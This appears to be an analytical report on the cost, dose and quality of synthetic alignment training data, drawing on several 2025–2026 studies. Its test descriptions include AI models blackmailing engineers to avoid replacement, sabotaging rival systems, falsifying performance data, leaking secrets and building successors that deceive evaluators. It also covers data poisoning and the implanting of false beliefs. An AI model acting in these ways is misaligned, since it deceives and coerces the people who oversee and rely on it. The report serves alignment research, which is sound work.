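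Finding the recipe for Hugging Face's FinePhrase corpus cost far more than generating the corpus. The team ran 90 experiments to find the best method, using about 111,000 hours (12.7 years) of chip time, more than seven times the 14,700 hours used for the final run. The experiments would cost $328,000, and including them raises the price from $0.09 to around $0.76 per million tokens. Other developers can now use the recipe for free, so they need not repeat the expense for data of the same kind. Alignment data will probably require a new search, since a Google DeepMind team working on it went through weeks of failed attempts.

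Much of the development cost is the cost of evaluation, because a developer can't tell from reading a corpus how it will affect a model and has to train one to find out. Niklaus and colleagues trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens for each of their main comparisons. They could afford this because a small model's reading comprehension or arithmetic gives a useful signal. But the conduct that worries alignment researchers most, such as sabotage during a long task, appears only in models that can carry out long tasks. Tice and colleagues used questions with two options because their models, at 6.9 billion parameters, were not capable enough for anything more realistic. The questions were cheap to run, even with eight versions of the prompt for each of 4,174 items.

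Staff time is harder to price because few teams record it. A specialist paid $150,000 a year costs nearly $3,000 a week, about six times the $500 bill for the first corpus. That bill excludes staff time and the work that outside groups did for Tice and colleagues. Hyperstition, a partner group, curated hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI for some of the experiments, and AISafety.info helped with a labelled collection of writing on AI safety.

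Specialist review is the cost most likely to change a budget. At four minutes per document, reading all of the nearly 15 million documents in the larger corpus would take a million hours and cost about $75 million. Reading a random sample of 1,000 would cost $5,000, ten times as much as generating the first corpus, and would reveal common faults but could miss rare ones. If reviewers found no faults in the sample, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about three documents in a thousand were faulty, but there could still be about 45,000 faulty documents in the corpus.

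### Cheap drafts and checked examples

A checked example can cost far more per token than a first draft, so a single price per token can mislead. In the first corpus, a document cost less than a tenth of a cent. With Fable 5.2 and the longer process estimated earlier, a 2,500-token document costs between 16 and 60 cents, depending on caching. Twelve minutes of a specialist's time adds $15 per document. At these rates, the 300 million tokens that Kutasov and colleagues assembled would cost between about $20,000 and $72,000 to generate, and the specialist's time would add $1.8 million.

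The extra money pays for a judgement about what the AI in the document should have done. A cheap draft only repeats the decision given in the prompt and adds a setting, a form and some reasons. This is useful when the decision is right, because a model may need to see it in many settings, but the generator will repeat a wrong decision just as fluently.

Tice and colleagues publish a few test questions on which GPT-5.2, acting as a helpful and honest assistant, chose the option they had marked as misaligned. In one, an AI has information that would help another AI solve a safety-critical problem, but it could share it only through a channel it isn't authorized to use. The researchers marked sharing as the aligned choice. Another reasonable developer would want the AI to stay within its permissions and ask. If a question like this went into the generator, it would yield about 2,800 documents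 praising an AI for going around a restriction. Each could be well written, and a reviewer who saw only one might let it pass.

Checking the decisions before generating the documents is therefore much cheaper. At the same four minutes each, a specialist could review all 2,671 questions behind the larger corpus for about $13,000, which would cover the intended lesson of all 15 million documents. Somebody would still have to sample the output, because the generator could misunderstand a sound decision or give bad reasons for it.

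Pleias saved money in a similar way. It bought 133 million tokens of examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model in 2025, and trained its small generators on them. The generators then wrote 600 times as much text. At Fable 5.2's batch price for output, the Gemini examples would cost about $2,700, on top of the $18,000 for the final run. For alignment data, the expensive examples could come from people, or from a frontier model with people checking its work. The small generator would then have to learn the reasons behind the decisions as well as the style, which is harder than copying the layout of a question about Wikipedia.

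## Experiments on how much data is needed

Researchers know much less about how many synthetic tokens a developer needs than about what each token costs. They have reduced bad behaviour with as few as 14 million tokens of alignment documents and with as many as 5.5 billion. The experiments used different models and tests, and added the documents at different points in training, so 14 million tokens might not have been enough in the experiment that used 5.5 billion.

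### One percent of the training data

The 5.5 billion tokens come from Tice and colleagues, who varied only the text about AI in their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The baseline model read 550 billion tokens of ordinary text in pretraining and midtraining. Another model read the same text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in all of which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts well. (They also trained models on filtered text and on documents about badly behaved AIs.)

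In one of the two-option test questions, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values while it appears to evaluators to be faithful. The prompt ends just after an opening bracket, and the base model completes it with A or B. The team had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to train the models on the format. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad option, averaged over four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the options.

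The synthetic text lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 9% on questions for which the generators had written documents, and from 40% to 6% on held-back questions with no matching documents. The model had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. It is harder to say how much more general, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts on AI safety. One set draws on a textbook and the other on blogs, essays and podcasts, but both pose the same kind of choice.

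Random guessing would score 50%, not far above the baseline's 45%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving a small model firm views where it had none. That is still useful, because a model without firm views can pick them up from whatever text comes next.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained both models in the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on preference pairs. The baseline model improved from 45% to 35%, while the model with the synthetic documents got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%, so the gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 22. The team attributes this to a mismatch in subject, since its documents are about deception and the pursuit of power, while the safety examples in the post-training data are mostly about toxic language and requests for dangerous help.

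Two ordinary open models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 17% and 15% on the same questions. Both are more capable than the baseline, averaging about 65% on seven tests of general ability compared with its 49%, and OLMo 3 went through a fuller version of the same post-training. On this test, 5.5 billion synthetic tokens brought a fairly weak model to roughly the score a stronger one reaches by conventional means. Nobody has added the documents to OLMo 3's training to see whether the two kinds of improvement combine.

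### Adding the documents late

A tenth of the text may give most of that benefit. Tice and colleagues trained two models on the same 500-million-token selection of synthetic documents. One model was trained on them only during midtraining, where they were mixed with 50 billion other tokens. The other was trained on them only in the extra billion-token stage after midtraining, where they made up half the text. The table gives misalignment rates on the questions that had matching documents. The last column gives the rates when the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

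| When the model read the documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| At the very end | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, models did better the later the documents came in training. After post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout was ahead, at 13.2% (lower is better), but the model trained on them at the very end was two points behind with an eleventh of the text. That gap means little, because changing the wording of the questions moves the scores by nearly as much and the team trained each model only once. When the team repeated the comparison with filtered web text, the order reversed, with 11.9% for documents at the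 end and 15.6% for documents throughout.

The midtraining result is odd. The model given the documents during midtraining read exactly the same ones as the model given them at the end, yet after post-training it chose the bad option 24% of the time instead of 15%. The documents given at the end were more recent and more concentrated, with synthetic text making up half of the tokens instead of 1%. The experiment can't separate the effects of recency and concentration. Neither explains why the model given documents throughout training held up so well, since its final stage also had only 1% synthetic text. Perhaps the 5 billion tokens it had read earlier made what it learned harder to undo. Tice and colleagues offer no firm explanation and describe the training dynamics as unintuitive.

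A base model may need fewer than 500 million synthetic tokens. The team tested its models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining, an interval that includes about 83 million synthetic tokens, and the models usually reached their final misalignment rate fairly early. But a base model's score is a poor guide to how much of the effect remains later, as the rise from 6% to 24% shows, and the extra documents might help the effect last even if they no longer change the score.

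The models trained on the synthetic text also did slightly worse on tests of general ability. The average over the seven tests fell from 49% to 45% for the model trained on the documents throughout, and to 47% for the two trained on them late. With documents throughout, scores fell by 11 points on simple science questions and on a test of everyday physical reasoning, but hardly at all on general knowledge. With documents added late, the science score stayed within two points of the baseline, but general knowledge fell by six. These uneven losses look at least partly like chance. Tice and colleagues also point out that their web dataset had been tuned by its creators to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition would be likely to lower the scores. Even so, a commercial developer would want to know whether a four-point loss was real before accepting it.

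### Anthropic's corpora of up to 350 million tokens

Kutasov and colleagues used models that can carry out tasks, so they could test behaviour with honeypot evaluations. These are staged scenarios where a model can gain something by acting badly, such as the one in which Claude could blackmail an engineer.

Their smallest experiment used 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow the constitution. The team trained a base model on the stories and then on a general set of chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The stories significantly reduced the misalignment rate, although the team had not prompted the generator to write about blackmail or anything like the test scenarios. Generating a corpus of this size with Claude Fable 5.2 by Dearnaley's recipe would cost about $1,100.

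The team then assembled a varied corpus of more than 300 million tokens, containing documents about the constitution and some fiction. Training on it lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, measured after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on corpora of different sizes, followed by the same chat data, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. More data therefore helps up to at least that amount, but the experiment did not find where the benefit ends.

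Some of the improvement along the curve may come from something other than size. In a related comparison of models trained on different amounts of text, the smaller corpora were not random subsets of the larger ones and had a slightly different mixture of documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect this to have had a noticeable effect, and they may be right. But a team usually gets better at writing documents as it adds to a corpus, so the largest corpus also contains the most of its best work. Drawing the smaller corpora at random from the largest would have ruled out this explanation without requiring any more documents.

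Anthropic also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with a separate mixture, which combines documents about the constitution with a greater emphasis on positive stories. Kutasov and colleagues call this mixture large but don't give its size, so the improvement from 25% on the earlier curve to 19% can't be credited to additional tokens.

Some evidence suggests that the stories were responsible instead. When the team added about 30 million tokens of them to its existing documents, blackmail and other bad conduct in the honeypots fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The main corpus had cut blackmail by a factor of about 2.4, so in the best case the new kind of text did as much with a tenth of the tokens. The stories showed AI characters setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, but the team isn't sure whether that content was responsible or whether any stories about kind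 AIs would have had the same effect.

Adding more demonstrations also helped. In one set of conversations, an assistant faces a temptation like those in the honeypots and explains why it won't give in. Enlarging this set from about 29 million tokens to 85 million reduced the misalignment rate from about 3% to 1%.

### Documents and demonstrations together

The experiments above varied the documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), also from Chloe Li's team, kept the documents the same and varied the number of demonstrations that followed. Its documents explain the model spec and the reasons behind it.

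In a small experiment, training on different documents led two copies of a model to generalize differently from the same chats. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta. They first trained one copy on documents saying that an assistant's tastes come from a belief that things should be affordable, and the other on documents attributing those tastes to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant says it prefers cream cheese to Brie. That preference could reflect a liking for cheap food, for American things, or just for cream cheese. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

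For the more serious test, the team wrote a spec about self-preservation. It draws on Buddhist writing on impermanence and explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The generated documents came to 41 million tokens. The demonstrations were simple conversations with one question and one answer, but in the test the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger.

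Training on both documents and demonstrations lowered the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Demonstrations alone, even with the assistant's reasoning written out, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. These figures are averages over four training runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this field. The method is called midtraining because the documents normally come before any chat training, but this test used models that had already been trained as assistants. In the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that they wanted to see the effect on finished models.

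Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the same 41 million document tokens. At every number of demonstrations, models trained on the documents did better than models that weren't. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many if the demonstrations had no written-out reasoning and 10 times as many if they did. Each curve comes from a single training run.

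How much this saves depends on who writes the demonstrations. At a ratio of 40, the documents plus 2,000 demonstrations would match 80,000 demonstrations alone. If a demonstration averages 500 tokens, the 78,000 no longer needed total 39 million tokens, almost exactly the size of the document corpus. If a model writes the demonstrations, the developer would only be replacing cheap text with about the same amount of other cheap text. If people write them at $50 each, the documents save $3.9 million.

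In one case, the advantage also disappears at the top of the range. Qwen3 trained on tens of thousands of demonstrations with written-out reasoning reached a misalignment rate near zero with or without the documents. The test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference, or the documents may be redundant once a model has enough good demonstrations. Li and colleagues themselves warn that the method might not add much to heavy reasoning training. The upper end of their range most resembles commercial practice. Even Tice and colleagues, with an academic budget, used 150,000 safety examples in post-training.

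### A fixed number, a fixed share or enough for each behaviour

A developer planning a much larger training run needs to know how these amounts scale. Dearnaley poses this as an open question with two possible answers, but there is also a third.

The amount of synthetic data needed could level off at a fixed number of tokens. Work by Souly and others, which Tice and colleagues cite, gives this some support. It found that attackers need to plant a nearly constant number of harmful documents in training data.

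Alternatively, the amount needed could be a fixed share of the training data. If a model estimates how AIs behave from how often each kind of behaviour appears in that data, the number of good examples has to grow in proportion to the rest.

The amount of data needed could also grow with the range of behaviours the developer wants to teach. A model may need separate text about shutdown, privacy and flattery, because what it learns about one doesn't reliably carry over to the others. The amount would then depend more on the length and detail of the constitution than on the size of the training run.

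Tice and colleagues can't tell from their main models whether the data needed is a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the training text, because every run had about 550 billion tokens of other text, so 5.5 billion tokens was always 1%. In a later experiment, 500 million tokens added at the very end of training worked about as well as 1% throughout, though they made up only 0.09% of all the text used to train that model. If the share matters, it must be the share of recent text. But the same 500 million tokens did much less when the team spread them through midtraining, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation either.

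Models that had already been trained on far more text provide better evidence against the idea that the data needed is a fixed share of all training. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. The 41 million tokens that Li and colleagues added equal about one for every 440,000 in Qwen2.5's pretraining, yet combined with demonstrations, they were enough to change the model's behavior in the email test. If the model had needed 1%, the documents would have had no visible effect. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much text it trains its models on, but if it is trillions of tokens, 350 million is also a tiny fraction.

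These results apply only to documents added late in training. A developer who mixes them in from the beginning may well need to maintain their proportion of the training data, since the model trains on so much other text afterwards.

The evidence is mixed on whether training documents affect behaviours they don't cover. Tice and colleagues' model improved by 85% on questions with no matching documents and by 79% on those with about 2,800 documents each, so a situation evidently doesn't need its own documents. But the same model's scores on a standard personality test, for traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, hardly changed. Training on five billion tokens about AIs resisting the temptation to seize power seems to have taught the model about that sort of temptation but not much about the rest of its character.

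Li and colleagues generated the same number of tokens of training data from each of three specs: five bare rules, the same rules with explanations of the values behind them, and the same rules divided into many detailed ones. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules. In Qwen2.5, for example, the model misused its own safety policy to justify doing harm in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed ones and 2% with the explanations. A developer can therefore train on a fuller spec without using more data, at least when starting from five short rules. If the amount of data needed does grow with the range of behaviours, it probably grows more slowly than the number of behaviours, because one good explanation can apply to many cases.

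Anthropic's curve fits two of the three answers equally well. The constitution is long, and a larger corpus covers more of it, which would explain why 350 million tokens weren't enough. But a fixed requirement of, say, a billion tokens would produce the same curve. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried doses from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that the effect grew only weakly with the dose. Their documents taught a charter of a few rules for assigning ships' crews, while Anthropic's taught a whole character. If the range of behaviours sets the requirement, one would expect the amount of text to matter less for the charter, as it did, but the two teams' methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

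On balance, the least likely of the three possibilities is that documents added late must make up a fixed share of the whole training run, and the most likely is that the amount needed depends on the range of behaviours. To test this directly, researchers could add the same documents to runs of, for instance, 50 billion, 500 billion and 5 trillion tokens, first keeping the number of documents equal across runs and then keeping their proportion equal. The largest of these runs would be expensive for a university but a minor expense for a company like Anthropic.

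### What this implies for a run of 15 trillion tokens

The three answers lead to very different amounts of text for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The table applies each answer to results from the experiments above. The costs assume Dearnaley's recipe at the November 2026 batch prices.

| Assumption | Synthetic tokens | Share of the run | Cost with Haiku 5.5 | Cost with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
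| Fixed number, as in Anthropic's largest corpus | 350 million | 0.002% | $350 | $28,000 |
| Fixed number, as in Tice and colleagues' main model | 5.5 billion | 0.04% | $5,500 | $440,000 |
| Fixed share, documents added at the end | 14 billion | 0.09% | $14,000 | $1.1 million |
| Fixed share, documents throughout | 150 billion | 1% | $150,000 | $12 million |
| Range of behaviours, 50 subjects | 2 billion | 0.01% | $2,000 | $160,000 |
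| Range of behaviours, 26,710 situations | 55 billion | 0.4% | $55,000 | $4.4 million |

The last two rows count behaviours differently, one by subject and the other by situation, because nobody knows how to count them. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens for one subject, self-preservation, so a full constitution with 50 subjects of that breadth would need about 2 billion. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens for 2,671 situations, or about 2 million each, and the second row assumes that a commercial model needs ten times as many situations at the same rate. This second estimate is almost certainly too high, since their model did just as well on situations it had never read about. With late insertion and the same tenfold increase, it would drop to 5 billion.

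The estimates range from 350 million to 150 billion tokens, a factor of more than 400. The difference is a minor expense for a leading company, but it makes the data much harder to check. At 2,500 tokens per document, 350 million tokens make 140,000 documents, which a team of specialists could read in about five years of combined working time at four minutes each. The 150 billion tokens would make 60 million documents, which would take roughly 2,000 years of the same work.

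A developer who believed that synthetic data must make up a fixed share of the training run could write less of it by training on the same documents repeatedly. Tice and colleagues' 5.5 billion tokens would have to be used about 27 times to make up 1% of the run. The smaller corpus would be easier to inspect closely, but every mistake in it would be repeated too, and none of these experiments tests whether a model still learns anything useful from a story after that many repetitions.

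## Experiments on how the quality and form of the data change the result

Anthropic reached a misalignment rate of about 1% with 85 million tokens of honeypot-like conversations, then matched it with only 3 million tokens of a different kind. The assistant behaves well in both datasets, but they cover different situations and their replies were revised to different degrees. Token count alone is therefore a poor guide to what a dataset will achieve.

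### Correct refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypot evaluations used to test the model. In each one, the system prompt gives the assistant a strong goal, and the assistant comes across an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The team generated responses and used a judge model to discard every transcript in which the assistant took the unethical option. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens. The average misalignment rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

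That is a small improvement from 10,000 correct answers to nearly the same question as the test. The team also tried a more sophisticated filter, which did even worse. It selected transcripts with the team's preference model, which learns from human comparisons and scores responses during reinforcement learning. The team thinks this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations. An existing grader can only select good behaviour that it can already identify, which is a problem when the developer is trying to teach something new.

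Better replies made much more difference. The team added instructions to the system prompt while the model generated its replies, and deleted them before training. Some versions asked for a single quality, such as honesty or deference to human decisions. The most successful one combined several, telling the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. Training on the resulting transcripts lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%. (In a shorter account of the work, Kutasov and colleagues describe this as rewriting the responses, but the full account has the model generate new ones.)

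The assistant does nothing wrong in either kind of transcript. In an excerpt written without extra instructions, an AI that inspects damaged boat propellers learns that staff want it to sabotage a rival system. It discusses its goals at length, then rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In an excerpt written with the combined instructions, an AI could falsify performance data to win an unfair comparison with another system. It explains why that would be deceptive, calls the comparison inadequate, and plans to document the problem and object through the proper channels.

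Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from admirable reasoning than from correct action alone. They repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. But the temporary instructions also specified what the model should value. The second AI's plan to object openly is a different action as well as a better explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

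In another variation, the team added an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses in the training data. This lowered the misalignment rate further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even when the prompt encouraged bad behavior.

### Advice to a user who faces the dilemma

In the set of 3 million tokens, which the team calls "difficult advice", a user asks for help with a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The power-grid conversation described earlier comes from this set. The conversations look very different from the honeypots because the assistant itself is never tempted. It has no email account to search and no rival to sabotage.

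Claude Sonnet 4 produced the set in six steps. The list below illustrates each step with the laboratory technician from the first section, using invented details.

1. Claude divides the constitution into sections. This conversation starts from the part about human oversight.
2. It invents a difficult situation with fairly high stakes, in which a technician wants to get round a rule that a colleague must countersign changes to the freezer alarms.
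3. It drafts the user's message. The technician introduces herself by name and explains the history of the rule in four tidy paragraphs.
4. It reviews the message and rewrites it. Now she just writes that he has gone home, she has his password, and what should the log entry say?
5. It drafts a reply, with a temporary system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution. The reply tells her that using his password is against policy and suggests waiting until morning.
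6. It reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the reply. The new version explains what the second signature is for and drafts a message to the supervisor on call.

The team then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, it rose to 19%, so the 3 million tokens of first-draft replies had almost no effect, even though Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. Similar instructions had been enough to bring the rate down to 3% with the honeypot transcripts, but that dataset was ten times as large and closely resembled the test.

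Experiments on teaching models false facts also found that some kinds of revision matter much more than others. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented false facts as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They began with poor documents that contradicted the false fact, referred to it vaguely and left placeholders for names unfilled. Claude then revised them with a different emphasis each time. The model believed the false facts much more readily when the revisions made the documents consistent or stated the fact more directly. Making the documents realistic helped much less, which fits the small effect of Anthropic's step 4. One round of revision improved the results, but a second left them unchanged or slightly worse.

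Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal research update, advises developers on a budget to save their best model for critique and rewriting. However, a separate rewrite may help less now than when Anthropic measured its benefit. Kutasov and colleagues expect that more recent models could combine some of the steps. A stronger generator may also produce in one attempt what took Sonnet 4 two.

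The model trained on the advice set also did better outside the honeypots. It had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence. Training on near-copies of a test also means that developers can no longer infer much from a good score about how the model behaves elsewhere.

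One transcript suggests how advice to users might carry over to the model's own decisions. Before this training, a model about to lose its position typically reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal, so it had to use information about an executive's affair. Afterwards, the model listed five options, including blackmail, spreading the gossip and raising concerns about the timetable. It considered the objections to each and decided to comply because the company had followed a legitimate process. This reasoning is much like the advice it had learned to give users.

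However, the advice set differs from the honeypot transcripts in several ways. A different party faces the dilemma, there are no tools, and Claude rewrote every reply with the constitution in view. Nobody has reported the result of rewriting the honeypot transcripts in the same way. Because the unrewritten advice performed so badly, the rewriting could explain much of the advantage that the paper attributes to the unfamiliar setting.

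### Documents and conversations with similar content

Anthropic also compared documents with conversations for teaching the constitution. The team prepared several sets of documents with different framings, for example that Anthropic wants Claude to have a trait, that Claude tends to have it, or that Claude prefers to act on it. Claude then turned each document into a conversation by inventing a question and lightly rewording the document as the answer. This kept the content nearly the same in both formats.

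With every framing, the models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that, with false facts, documents set in a fictional context worked better than the same number of tokens of plain exposition.

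A much larger gap appears in an experiment on compassion for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs. They tested both with 26 questions, some of which don't mention animal welfare. In one, a farmer wants to spray 1,200 acres of corn against aphids. A judge model passed or failed each answer on criteria such as whether it identified harm to animals and offered practical ways to reduce it. The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals and tested them again.

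| Ordinary training examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row greatly overstates the advantage of documents as a form. The model learned from every token of the documents but only from the assistant's side of the conversations, where replies averaged 74 tokens. It therefore trained on 5.12 million tokens from documents and 0.19 million from conversations, a 27-fold difference that Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge. A model that has learned to answer in about 74 tokens also has little room to satisfy several criteria. That may be why the question-and-answer model's score rose by 11 points after training on conversations unrelated to animals. The researchers suspect that the rise came from a difference in structure between the two kinds of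 conversation.

Slocum and colleagues tested this point more directly. When they trained the model only on the assistant's replies, chats were worse than documents at implanting false facts, but chats worked as well as documents when they also trained it on the user's messages. Kutasov and colleagues cite the study as support for using documents, but it shows an advantage only over the usual way of training on chats, which uses the assistant's replies alone. In Anthropic's comparison, the answers contained nearly all of the original text, so a shortage of training tokens is less likely to explain the result.

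Documents seem better at teaching a model facts about its intended character than at making it act accordingly. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on both kinds of data and found that documents were much better for teaching it to state the intended traits. Its early document-trained models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Anthropic's models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This is a reason for developers to use both kinds of data, as Anthropic does.

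### Density, variety and the choice of generator

Documents of the same length can contain very different amounts of information about how an AI should behave. Tice and colleagues trained a model on long stories from Hyperstition about well-behaved AIs, but these improved the model less than the team's main synthetic documents did. One of the researchers suggested in an online discussion that this may be because the stories are closer to novels than to blog posts or science articles, and contain perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of the AI's conduct in the same length of text. If so, a billion tokens of the stories would teach about as much as 50 million tokens of articles.

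The estimate is rough and may not hold for fiction in general. Anthropic's much shorter stories, which narrated the AI character's thoughts as it made decisions, produced a clear improvement. A text's length and directness may matter more than whether it is fiction.

The variety of the documents mainly affects how widely a model applies what it learns from them. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. This hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions about a false fact, but more varied documents made the model much more likely to apply the fact to related problems, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. An alignment dataset has to work in situations its writers did not anticipate, so a developer who tests only with direct questions could easily miss the harm done by repetitive data.

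The same study offers limited evidence on training repeatedly on a small corpus. The researchers cut the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 without shortening the training, so each document was repeated about 20 times. The model learned plausible facts as well as before, but for one implausible claim, the rate at which it gave the false answer fell from 80% to 50%. Repetition may therefore be safest when the documents agree with what the model has already learned, which is usually not the case when a developer wants to change what it has learned about AI.

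The choice of generator can also change the result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same templates to three models. Training on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7% on their test, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast. They think a model trained for broad instruction-following may write better alignment data. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge, and may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. Each score also comes from a single training run.

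### Evidence from other models and tests

Anthropic ran its experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or on their base models. It also chose the honeypots, wrote the training data and graded the results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh likewise developed their animal-welfare questions alongside their documents. Researchers who choose a test while refining a method can unintentionally favour the method, so results on other models and tests are stronger evidence.

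Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on conversations similar to difficult advice and tested it on four quite different tasks. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to agree with increasingly severe delusions. In another, it can violate constraints to meet a performance target. The training improved its results on all four tasks, with gains ranging from mild to significant, and its general ability stayed roughly the same.

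In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tried to separate the effect of the content from that of the format. They had Claude Opus 5 write 45 million tokens of advice conversations and stories based on Anthropic's constitution. By nearly the same process, it wrote another 45 million based on a handbook about working carefully, which had no ethical content. They used each corpus to train small add-on modules for open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The constitution modules almost completely stopped the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, from leaking embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid shutdown.

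They then subtracted the changes made by the handbook module, which cancels whatever the two corpora have in common, such as tone and layout. What remained was at least as effective, so much of the effect must come from the ethical content. The effects were somewhat smaller and more variable in the other three model families. Claude models also judged the results, so the study is not fully independent of the model family that wrote the data.

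The importance of explaining reasons is less certain. In *Constitutional midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written about the constitution. They trained some copies of the model on documents with an explicit passage of reasoning and others on the same documents without it. They also varied whether the most basic values came first. On average, the documents reduced blackmail by about 18 percentage points compared with a control model, and neither the reasoning nor the order made a lasting difference. Removing the reasoning shortened the corpus from 258 million tokens to 137 million, so nearly half of the text seems to have added little.

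This only partly conflicts with Anthropic's results. Anthropic's conversations train the model to give reasons in its own replies, which it can also do in a honeypot, whereas documents only give it reasoning to read. Cho and colleagues also warn that their reasoning passages may not have been specific enough to teach anything extra. But Li and colleagues got much better behaviour from rules with explanations than from bare rules, so a good explanation in a document can evidently help. Developers should probably test long passages of deliberation before adding them to every document.

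### How much more a better token is worth

The advice set's advantage puts a limit on how much a developer should pay for quality. If 3 million tokens of one kind do the same job as 85 million of another, the two sets cost the same when

> price per token of the small set = (85 ÷ 3) × price per token of the large set

The small set can therefore cost up to 28 times as much per token before the large one becomes cheaper. At the November 2026 batch prices, single unchecked drafts from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $20 per million tokens, so 85 million would cost $1,700. The advice set would reach that total at $567 per million tokens. Dearnaley's recipe, which includes a comparable amount of rewriting, costs $80 per million, or $240 for the whole advice set.

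The 28-fold figure is imprecise because Anthropic's tests could barely distinguish a misalignment rate of 1% from one of 2%. Training on 29 million tokens of honeypot transcripts had already brought the rate to about 3%, so the honeypot set may have matched the advice set well before 85 million tokens. If it did so at 29 million, the developer could pay only about ten times as much per token, or $193 per million, which is still more than twice the cost of the recipe.

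A better generator fits within the same limit if it costs only moderately more. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 20 million tokens from Claude Haiku 3.5 and $16 for the same amount from GPT-4.1 Nano, a fivefold difference. Combining the better generator with a recipe that costs four times as much as a single draft would make each token 20 times as expensive, which is within the 28-fold limit but above the tenfold one.

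The 80-fold gap between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 exceeds both limits. Single drafts from Haiku would cost $21 for 85 million tokens, about $220 less than the rewritten advice from Fable. Nobody has tested whether Haiku's transcripts would work as well. Even if they did, few developers would accept a worse result on the broader assessment to save $220.

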